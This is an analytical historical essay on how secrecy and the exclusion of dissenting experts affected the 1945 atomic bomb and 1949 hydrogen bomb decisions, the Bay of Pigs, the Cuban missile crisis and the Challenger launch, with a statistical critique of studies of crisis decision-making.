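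### Who heard the objections in 1945

Franklin Roosevelt restricted discussion of nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials in 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, then told the scientists to build the bomb and leave policy alone. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr still met both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944. He argued that the secret wouldn't last and that only openness between the powers could prevent an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt before Churchill refused. Wellerstein thinks Bohr persuaded neither, and a note the two leaders signed that September supports Wellerstein's view. In it, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and called for steps to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

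Harry Truman became president when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. As a senator investigating war spending, he had dropped his questions about the project when Stimson asked him to. Stimson mentioned the bomb to him on his first evening in office, and on 25 April he and Groves explained it properly. Stimson's memorandum said that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a whole city. Most of the memorandum was about the danger once other countries had such weapons. It proposed a committee to advise on policy, and Truman agreed.

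Stimson chaired this Interim Committee. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, represented Truman, and the other members were officials and scientific administrators. The physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed its Scientific Panel. The committee and the panel met on 31 May and discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb instead of attacking a city. The next day, the committee met without the panel and adopted Byrnes's proposal to use the bomb on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, as soon as possible and without warning.

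Byrnes had already heard Szilard's objections in person. Szilard had tried to see Truman, but Truman's staff sent him to Byrnes's home in South Carolina on 28 May. By Szilard's account, Byrnes replied that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

The panel was allowed to tell colleagues that the committee existed, and Compton invited the Chicago scientists to submit their views. Seven of them, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, finished the Franck Report on 11 June, ten days after the committee made its recommendation. They predicted that the Soviet Union could repeat the work within a few years, whatever the Americans concealed. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would need, and recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries.

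Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't meet Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. Compton attached a note saying that the report failed to mention the lives the bomb might save.

Stimson's aide George Harrison then asked the Scientific Panel to consider a demonstration. On 16 June the panel answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. It added that scientists disagreed about the question and that it had no special competence in political or military matters. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that "we didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Some senior officials knew a good deal about it because they were reading intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages. The people best able to judge what a demonstration would look like therefore didn't know how close Japan was to surrender. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed its advice.

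Six days later one of its members, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, changed his mind and wrote that Japan should have two or three days' warning. The last attempt was a petition that Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed on 17 July.

| Objection | What it asked for | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 11 June | A demonstration before any attack | Stimson's office, on 12 June |
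| Bard's memorandum, 27 June | Two or three days' warning | Harrison, who passed it to Stimson |
| Szilard's petition, 17 July | No attack unless Japan had refused published surrender terms | Compton, then Groves's deputy, then Groves, then Stimson's office on 1 August |

No record shows that Truman read any of the three. Groves held Szilard's petition for about a week. On 25 July, the day he received it, the Army ordered the first bomb to be dropped after about 3 August and further bombs as they became ready. Ord says that Byrnes stopped the petition, but Ord seems to have confused it with Szilard's visit to Byrnes in May. By the time Szilard handed over the petition, Byrnes was Secretary of State and was with Truman at the Potsdam conference in Germany.

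### Shut out or outweighed?

This timetable supports the view that officials shut out the dissenters. The committee decided before the Franck Report existed, and the petition moved slowly through the hands of a man who wanted to use the bomb. Groves had also complained to the committee on 31 May about scientists of "doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty". He later described Truman's decision as one of "noninterference". If so, the people who made the plan had most of the real authority, even though Truman had the right to decide.

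Truman may also have misunderstood the plan. On 25 July he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors and not at women and children. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima, which had a military headquarters and a large civilian population. By Ord's figures it killed about 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months. On 10 August, after the second bomb hit Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express authority.

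But officials did consider a demonstration of the bomb. They discussed it at lunch, sent the idea to four eminent physicists and returned to it on 21 June. Byrnes heard about the danger of an arms race from Szilard himself. Bard, a member of the committee, raised the question of warning Japan, and Stimson received his memorandum. Officials expected an invasion to kill a great many people and thought a demonstration might fail.

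The scientists didn't agree among themselves either. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to sign Szilard's petition. In a letter of 2 July that Wellerstein has published, Teller wrote that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month, 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, and 15% wanted whatever military use would end the war fastest. Compton told the Army that the most popular answer matched his own preference. But some who chose it may have pictured an attack on a city, and others a blast over empty land.

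Officials seem to have considered the demonstration but largely ignored the argument for it. The Franck Report was mostly about the world after the war, while the panel had to say whether a demonstration would end the current one. That question was narrower, and the Chicago scientists had no advantage in answering it. The panel did recommend telling the Soviet Union about the bomb in advance. At Potsdam, Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, which Stalin already knew from his spies.

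Reading the Franck Report probably would not have changed Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb. He had been president for three months, and the advisers he trusted knew the report's main proposal and had rejected it. He might have thought harder about the target, or about how long to wait between the two bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led some American scientists and officials to call for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project, sought advice from its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed a crash programme.

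Their report of 30 October separates the facts unusually clearly from the question of acceptable risk. On the facts, the members agreed that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They disagreed about whether to renounce it unconditionally. In the majority annex, six members said that the United States should never build the Super because it might become a weapon of genocide. In the minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to make the American promise not to build it conditional by inviting other countries to join. They argued that if one of those countries broke the promise, its test would probably be detectable and America could answer with the atomic bombs it already had.

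The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super to announce a policy publicly, but the government did not do so before Truman decided.

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed going ahead, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean were in favour. Truman then appointed a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. It held only two full meetings. Between the two meetings, Johnson took a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, straight to Truman, who told an aide that it made a lot of sense.

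On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended finding out whether the weapon would work. They spent about seven minutes with Truman. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but began to explain his doubts, and Truman, by Lilienthal's account, cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision the same day.

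Sixteen people gave formal advice: nine on the scientific committee, five commissioners, and the two cabinet secretaries who joined Lilienthal. The Joint Chiefs, a committee of Congress, and a few physicists who wanted the bomb also pressed their views. Very few others knew enough to argue. But Fuchs, who was by then confessing his espionage to British investigators, had attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946.

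The dissenters of 1949 had advantages that Franck lacked. They sat on official bodies, wrote before the decision and put their objections in the record, and the chairman of the Commission spoke for their side in the president's office. After listening to Oppenheimer, Acheson said he couldn't see how one could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The two men disagreed about how the Soviet Union was likely to behave, and no American had information that could settle the question.

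Still, more scientific advice would probably have been useful. Calculations in 1950 showed that the hydrogen bomb design debated in 1949 didn't work. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951, and the United States tested it in 1952. A wider group of physicists might have found the flaw before Truman decided. They might also have found the better design sooner, which opponents of the bomb would not have wanted.

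### How many bombs were there?

The online essay *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, relying on the historian David Rosenberg, says that Truman and his senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the American stockpile as it grew. This seems right for the first years after the war, but it goes too far about Truman himself. Lilienthal briefed him in April 1947, and as a precaution the Commission left the number out of the document and told him orally. Truman was shocked by how low it was. Declassified government figures put the stockpile at 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948.

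Before that briefing, the president was dealing with the Soviet Union without knowing how few bombs the United States had. Military planners didn't know either, and a plan to attack 50 cities is of little use if there are parts for only a dozen bombs.

The opposite problem appeared in the 1950s. The essay describes how the arsenal grew from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000 under Dwight Eisenhower, while the Strategic Air Command planned to use nearly all of them at once. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, criticised parts of the strategy. The bomber commanders hadn't shared their intelligence with these analysts, so they could dismiss the criticism. Secrecy let the planners avoid competent critics, but it can't explain the whole build-up, since the arsenal kept growing after Eisenhower learned that the plans were excessive.

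### Races against opponents who weren't racing

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany gave up any large effort to build one in 1942, but the Allies knew little about this until late in the war. Ord is surprised by how little they spied on the German programme. In 1943 their ignorance led some leading American scientists to begin theoretical work on radioactive poisons, which they feared Germany might use.

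By the end of 1944 there was much better evidence about the German bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard that the Germans had abandoned it, and he left. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why. In his 1985 account, Rotblat gave reasons other than secrecy for why his colleagues stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though the surrender was public knowledge.

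Belief in a missile gap was a later mistake of the same kind. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that in 1958 he read secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet intercontinental missiles within two or three years. He and his colleagues thought they were trying to prevent a surprise attack. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures. Photographs from secret U-2 flights over the Soviet Union also gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the gap, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

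In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the CORONA satellite to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg remembers the figure as four missiles, against about 40 American ones. By either figure, the feared Soviet lead didn't exist. The United States had been racing against a force that was mostly a bluff by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

Soviet secrecy caused the mistake and American secrecy prolonged it, but the evidence that corrected it came from a secret satellite. Publishing that evidence sooner would have had the drawback of showing Khrushchev how much the Americans could see and that nobody believed his bluff any longer. When a Pentagon official announced American superiority in October 1961, the announcement publicly humiliated him.

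These cases suggest that people who believe they are in a race to build a weapon should look hard for evidence that the other side is building one too, and should be suspicious when secrecy prevents them from checking. It is also risky for experts to assume that they can influence how a technology is used once they have built it. Szilard helped to start the American programme with a letter to Roosevelt in 1939, when the government needed persuading. In July 1945, when the government had its bomb, he couldn't get a petition about its use delivered to President Truman.

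The first warning is hard to act on. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and that better information could have made things worse. Before 1942, accurate news of the German work would probably have made the Americans work faster. If the Germans had known in 1942 how serious the Americans were, they might well have expanded their programme instead of dropping it.

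### What would wider access have changed?

Ord's main criticism is that Roosevelt and Bush were wrong to exclude the scientists from policy. He suggests that the government should have commissioned written advice from them, with no obligation to follow it. The government partly did this when it appointed the Scientific Panel, but it did so very late and asked a narrow question. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of his proposal, because the government asked in time and received excellent advice, yet Truman did the opposite of what it recommended. Ord's proposal would have made the decision on the atomic bomb better informed, but might not have changed it.

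Ord's other proposal concerns a technical danger. In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues calculated that it could not, but no outsider reviewed their work. Ord thinks a second team should have worked on the problem separately, and a red team should have argued against going ahead. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, where Los Alamos scientists predicted an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. One mistake doesn't show how often such calculations fail, and a threefold error wouldn't matter if the safety margin was much larger than that. But a second team of people who already held clearances could have checked the margin.

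The risk of leaks depends on who gets the information. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were Soviet spies. At that rate, admitting another 100 people would create up to about a 10% chance of letting in at least one spy. The risk was probably higher for senior posts, where spies were more common. Ord thinks that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals within two months to two years. His estimate is relevant to proposals for a government-run AI project.

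On 1 November 1949, two days after the scientists reported on the hydrogen bomb, a senator on the atomic energy committee revealed on television that America was trying to build one, while complaining about poor secrecy. By Lilienthal's account, Truman cut him short in January and said there had been so much talk about the bomb that he had no alternative but to go ahead.

However, much of the exclusion in 1945 did not protect any secrets. Franck, Szilard and Bard already knew about the bomb, and so did Truman, so giving him their three documents would not have revealed it to anyone new.

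## Did better procedure explain success in the Cuban missile crisis?

In April 1961, President Kennedy let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and within three days Castro's forces had killed or captured most of them. In October 1962, Kennedy got the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba without a war. Many of the same people advised him both times, but they worked differently the second time. Irving Janis used the Bay of Pigs as an example of groupthink and the missile crisis as an example of how to avoid it.

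### The Bay of Pigs

The CIA began planning the invasion under Eisenhower, and Kennedy inherited the plan. The exiles were supposed to hold a beachhead long enough for other Cubans to turn against Castro. CIA analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro was very popular, but the staff who ran the operation kept the plan secret from them. Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to let his Cuba specialists study the plan. By his account, Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because the secret was too closely held.

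Secrecy mainly shut out the State Department's specialists rather than its leaders. A chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces shows that Rusk and his deputy, Chester Bowles, attended a briefing on 22 January 1961, two days after Kennedy took office. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, therefore overstated the secrecy in his later memorandum to Kennedy about what had gone wrong. According to the National Security Archive, he complained that the CIA had kept the department completely in the dark.

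Schlesinger also wrote that "the case against the operation was never fully stated". Several people had stated parts of it. Schlesinger warned Kennedy in a memo on 11 February, which the A-Mark Foundation also quotes, that nobody would believe the United States was uninvolved and that the invasion would destroy the new administration's goodwill abroad. But he said little at the meetings and later reproached himself for it. Bowles put his objections in a memo to Rusk, who didn't pass it on. Rusk also had doubts and admitted years later that he should have made them clear. Senator William Fulbright denounced the plan in front of Kennedy on 4 April. Kennedy then asked others at the table for their views, and none came out clearly against it.

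Kennedy also misunderstood some of the advice he did get. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of the plan and gave it a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said that he had meant about 30%, but the report didn't include a number. Kennedy also believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the mountains and fight as guerrillas. That might have worked at the original landing site, but he had asked for a quieter one, and the new site was about 80 miles from the mountains, across swamps. The inquiry that followed concluded that this escape route didn't exist and that the belief in it had greatly influenced Kennedy's approval. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* includes a CIA memorandum from the inquiry on what briefing, if any, the exiles had received on becoming guerrillas.

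The CIA's leaders blamed the failure on Kennedy's decision the night before the landing to cancel a second air strike on Castro's planes, which went on to sink the exiles' supply ships. Even with that strike, the exiles would have faced a much larger army with no popular uprising to help them. A specialist on Cuba could have said that an uprising was unlikely, and the planners could have seen the swamps on a map.

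Schlesinger thought the discussions had needed someone whose job was to raise every objection. He also studied British intelligence for Kennedy, and in a memo of 18 May 1961 he said the important feature of the British system was that it kept the secret service under "continuous policy control" (National Security Archive, 2026). But in his first memorandum he argued against attempting operations like the invasion at all. That advice would have ruled out the invasion however well Kennedy's advisers discussed it, so it wasn't a process reform.

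### What ExComm did differently

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called together about a dozen officials, later known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They met in secret for six days before he announced the discovery.

Members' memoirs are the source for most of what people admire about ExComm. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. Members were supposed to question any part of the problem, not just defend their departments. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, pressed the others on weak arguments. The group heard from outsiders and from Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev. Members who favoured an air strike and those who favoured a blockade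 wrote separate papers, then exchanged and criticised them.

The group seems to have changed its mind as a result. On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites. By 20 October most of them preferred a naval blockade, which Kennedy could follow with an attack if it failed. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to bomb. Six days of argument probably made an immediate attack less likely, which is the best evidence that the new procedure mattered.

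Some evidence also suggests why a wider mix of advisers would help. *Informing the Leader* analyses 5,400 texts from American crises during the Cold War and finds that an adviser's post affected what he told the president but didn't predict which policies he recommended. Some advisers concentrated on military facts, which are easier to assess, and others on the adversary's politics. If that is right, a president who leaves out his diplomats loses information about the other side's intentions, even if his generals aren't pushing for war. At the Bay of Pigs, the missing information was about Cuban politics.

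But the missile crisis is only partly a success for open discussion. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes the psychologist Clark McCauley's point that the crisis involved two decisions. ExComm quickly agreed on a tough military response, then spent days deciding which one. McCauley classed the first decision as groupthink and only the second as careful. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, also applies Janis's theory to the crisis, which Janis himself used as a contrast to groupthink.

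### What ExComm didn't decide and didn't know

On 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed a trade because it would look like selling out an ally. Kennedy kept returning to the idea, and said that most reasonable people would think it fair. That evening he met eight advisers in the Oval Office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would promise the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed within a few months if the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. The group decided to tell nobody else, so the vice-president, the director of the CIA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not know about the promise, even though they all sat on ExComm.

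Kennedy promised the Soviets that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, and he kept this secret from part of ExComm, the committee that people credit with the success. He may have been right to, since somebody in the full group might have leaked the promise or fought it. The promise may not have settled the crisis, because Soviet records suggest that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw when he heard about it. Still, it was Kennedy's most important concession, so ExComm seems an odd model of open deliberation.

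The secret also distorted later accounts of the crisis. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, portrayed the Jupiters as separate from any deal. Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit account of the bargain. When Janis wrote about ExComm in 1972, he relied on a public record that its members had sanitized.

ExComm's members did not know some of the most dangerous facts. The Soviet Union had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, roughly four times the CIA's estimate. Those troops had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an American invasion. Former Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara learned about these weapons only in 1992. The Navy dropped small explosive charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, and nobody in ExComm knew that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

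This is a different problem from a hidden profile, because discussion could not have brought out facts that nobody in the room had. The group could still choose an option that would be less disastrous if its information was incomplete, and a blockade was better than an invasion in that respect. But ExComm also kept the invasion ready, and might have recommended it if Khrushchev had held out for another few days.

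Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, the decision people praise carried at least a one in three chance of catastrophe. There may have been no safer choice, since doing nothing had risks too. But if war had followed, historians would have read the same transcripts and asked why the group never seriously considered leaving the missiles where they were. The peaceful ending makes the procedure look better, as Baron and Hershey's experiments would predict.

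### Are the two decisions comparable?

The people and the place were similar, but almost everything else changed along with the procedure.

| | Bay of Pigs | Missile crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's time in office | Three months | 21 months |
| Source of the plan | Inherited, with the CIA as its advocate | Advisers worked out options after the discovery |
| Aim | Overthrow a government while hiding American involvement | Get the missiles removed |
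| Time to decide | Nearly three months | Six days before the blockade, 13 in all |
| Opponent's choices | Castro had to win or lose power | Khrushchev could withdraw and stay in power |
| Cost of failure | Humiliation and the loss of the exiles | Possibly nuclear war |

The aim in 1962 was easier to achieve because Khrushchev could agree to it, and in return the settlement gave him an American promise not to invade Cuba. However, officials had more time to make the earlier decision. Fear of nuclear war probably made people more careful in 1962, whatever the rules of the meeting.

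The first decision also affected the second. Kennedy had learned to distrust confident advice from the CIA and the military, and he had replaced the CIA's director and its head of operations. The effects of these changes can't be separated from those of the new procedure. The failed invasion may also have helped cause the missile crisis, because Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from another invasion.

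In 1998 Roderick Kramer, a psychologist at Stanford, raised a more basic doubt about the comparison. He re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis hadn't had, and concluded that Janis had exaggerated the influence of small-group pressures. He argued that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and particularly wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. Kennedy had called for tougher action against Castro during his election campaign. If he cancelled the invasion, he would have to disband 1,400 angry exiles who could tell the newspapers that he had lost his nerve.

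If Kramer is right, more debate would have helped less than Janis thought. Someone arguing the other side could have told Kennedy that the invasion would probably fail, but not that cancelling it was politically safe. Yet Kennedy surely didn't expect such a complete defeat, which hurt his reputation more than cancelling would have. He cared about politics, but he was also wrong about the escape route, and Kramer's evidence doesn't rule out that better advice could have corrected that mistake.

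The Bay of Pigs plan began under Eisenhower's formal staff system, while ExComm, which handled the missile crisis, was an improvised committee. Both facts weaken the argument in American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut*, which blames the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam on Kennedy's decision to dismantle that system. The lessons of ExComm also didn't last. In August 1963, less than a year after the missile crisis, Kennedy again acted without a full discussion when he approved a cable that encouraged a coup against the president of South Vietnam. It was a Saturday, and several senior officials were away. After the coup, he said in a private recording that he shouldn't have consented without a meeting where McNamara and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could give their views.

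Even if the two cases were perfectly matched, they would be weak evidence that good procedure helps. Suppose two possibilities seem equally likely at first: good procedure raises the chance of success from 70% to 80%, or procedure makes no difference and the chance is always 75%. If procedure helps, the chance of a failure with poor procedure and a success with good procedure is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. Seeing both results should therefore raise one's confidence that procedure helps from 50% to about 56%.

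### Studies of many crises

In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) compared 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each one for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as a poor search for information or a failure to reconsider rejected options. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

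Using separate people to rate the outcomes was a sensible precaution, but hindsight can still affect the process scores if historians look harder for faults after a failure, as could have happened in Janis's own work. Suppose procedure has no effect, and the number of symptoms in a crisis typically varies by about 1.5 either side of the average (a standard deviation of 1.5). If historians find 1.5 more symptoms in failures than in successes simply because they look harder, and half the crises are failures, the correlation between symptoms and failure will be about 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 19 cases, that is almost statistically significant.

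Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that new evidence showed the sources behind the study's score for the missile crisis were incomplete. He thought this cast doubt on the study's conclusions and on its criteria for a good decision. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Whoever was right about ExComm, it is worrying that new evidence could reopen the score of the study's best-documented case, because the other 18 had fewer records to correct mistakes. Secrecy is one reason records can be scarce. Rusk recalled that people put very little about the Bay of Pigs on paper, to protect the secret.

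Studying what people said at the time can reduce hindsight bias. Esser describes a 1979 study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed public statements by leaders in several of Janis's cases. In the groupthink cases, leaders talked about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more. Contrary to the theory, they weren't more negative about their opponents. Public statements can mislead, though, because a leader may simplify to sell a policy that he discussed carefully in private.

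Tetlock and four colleagues later compared ten cases with descriptions of ideal groupthink and ideal careful decision-making. They agreed with Janis about his original seven cases. But the failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran didn't fit the groupthink pattern, so a decision can go badly without it. Tetlock's team found strong links between structural and procedural faults and the symptoms of groupthink, but little sign that closeness or stress mattered. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which builds on the study of 19 crises, also links errors in handling information to leaders who aren't impartial and to a lack of methodical procedure. These findings agree, but they partly rely on the same crises and the same kind of histories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

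In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, Beckner compares the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam, and reports that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. This is nearly true by definition, since groupthink includes failing to examine alternatives. Connecting the process with results is harder.

The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow have done the most to test that connection. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), they examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. They scored the process from extensive reading of case studies and had 21 foreign-policy experts rate the results. Better group organisation and better handling of information predicted better results, while stress and lack of time hardly mattered. This is some evidence against the objection that easy situations produce both orderly meetings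 and good results, although a measure of stress may miss much of what makes a problem hard.

Schafer and Crichlow's later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases across nine administrations. In a review, Fulton (2010) counts 37 variables, including 11 for the situation and seven for the leader's personality. Again the group's structure and process were related to results, while only one of the situational variables was significant. But with nearly as many variables as cases, patterns can easily appear by chance. If none of the 37 had any effect, testing each separately at the usual 5% level would still produce about two significant results, on average, for each kind of outcome.

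Fulton also reports that leaders who distrusted other people's motives had consistently worse decision processes. Such a leader may both hold bad meetings and provoke his opponents, in which case changing the meetings without changing the leader might not help much. Schafer and Crichlow acknowledge that they measured only one side of each conflict. The other side mattered a great deal in the missile crisis, because the result depended on Khrushchev's willingness to back down.

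These studies include only crises that happened, so they may miss disputes that good procedure helped a president settle early. Leaving out those disputes would make good procedure look less useful than it is. Hindsight in the scoring has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### How many decisions would be enough?

Suppose good procedure raises the chance of a good result from 70% to 80%. For decisions about nuclear weapons, that would be a very valuable improvement. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of decisions they need in each group is then approximately

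$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290.$$

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the improvement. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

To detect the improvement, researchers need about 290 decisions with good procedure and 290 with poor procedure. At the rate Herek and colleagues found crises to study, collecting that many would take about 800 years. The largest of these studies of American crises has 39 decisions. If half of them had good procedure, the study would have roughly a one in nine chance of detecting the improvement. It could reliably detect a rise from 70% to nearly 100%, but hardly anyone thinks better procedure makes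 that much difference.

The actual studies graded their outcomes instead of sorting them into successes and failures, which gives somewhat more information per case. We can still estimate how strong a correlation each study would be likely to detect by treating it as a simple test of one measure of process against one measure of outcome.

| Study | Cases | Correlation it would detect 80% of the time |
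|---|---|---|
| Herek and colleagues | 19 | 0.60 |
| Schafer and Crichlow, 2002 | 31 | 0.48 |
| Schafer and Crichlow, later book | 39 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.60 would result if half the decisions succeeded 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The improvement from 70% to 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. With 19 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.12, a study of that size could find a significant result only by overstating it about fourfold.

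So either procedure has an enormous effect on crises, or these studies were partly lucky or biased in its favour. Procedure probably has a moderate effect that hindsight has made look larger. The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent, but the thirty-nine decisions came from only nine administrations, and a president tends to run his meetings in a similar way each time. They therefore provide less evidence than thirty-nine independent decisions would.

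*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro, 2025) reviews a book by the political scientist Tyler Jost that covers many more cases, from 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. In the governments Jost calls "integrated", officials can get information to the leader, and departments can see and check each other's information. In "siloed" governments, departments report to the leader but not to each other, and in "fragmented" ones, the leader mostly shuts them out. Integrated governments were less likely to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their aims.

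This is better evidence than the American studies provide, partly because Jost classifies standing institutions and doesn't have to judge the quality of a particular discussion. It also suggests that Kennedy may have succeeded partly because Khrushchev had made a badly informed decision. Khrushchev started the crisis, and he kept his foreign ministry and intelligence service out of the main bodies that advised him.

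But leaders choose their institutions, and Jost finds that they tend to shut officials out when they see them as a political threat. A leader who feels threatened might also start reckless crises for other reasons, such as wanting to look strong at home. Mastro adds that officials may not have good information to share, and that leaders can misread accurate advice because it conflicts with what they already believe.

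## Did reforms after one failure prevent the next at NASA and in US intelligence?

Comparing many crises doesn't isolate the effect of procedure very well, so another approach is to follow one organisation through a failure, an inquiry, a reform and a second test. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then had a narrow escape with the Starliner capsule in 2024. The American intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were wrong about Iraq's weapons a year later, and Congress reorganised them in 2004.

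### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to keep hot gas in. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past the first seal on that flight. The temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing that night.

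Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, attacked this reasoning on a conference call. One said the advice appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The vice-president changed his mind, and four managers decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

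The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the argument. The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, thought the officials would probably have called off the launch if they had known all the facts. It also found that NASA had made the contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers broke no rules the night before the launch, and that the real mistake had built up over years. Her account differs from the simplest one, in which managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed no damage. Engineers studied the problem and found a reason to accept it. When later flights came back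 safely with more damage, they accepted that too. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, explains as the gradual redefinition of an anomaly as normal. She used *structural secrecy* for the way layers of an organisation fail to pass on information, which, unlike internal secrecy, can happen without anyone hiding anything.

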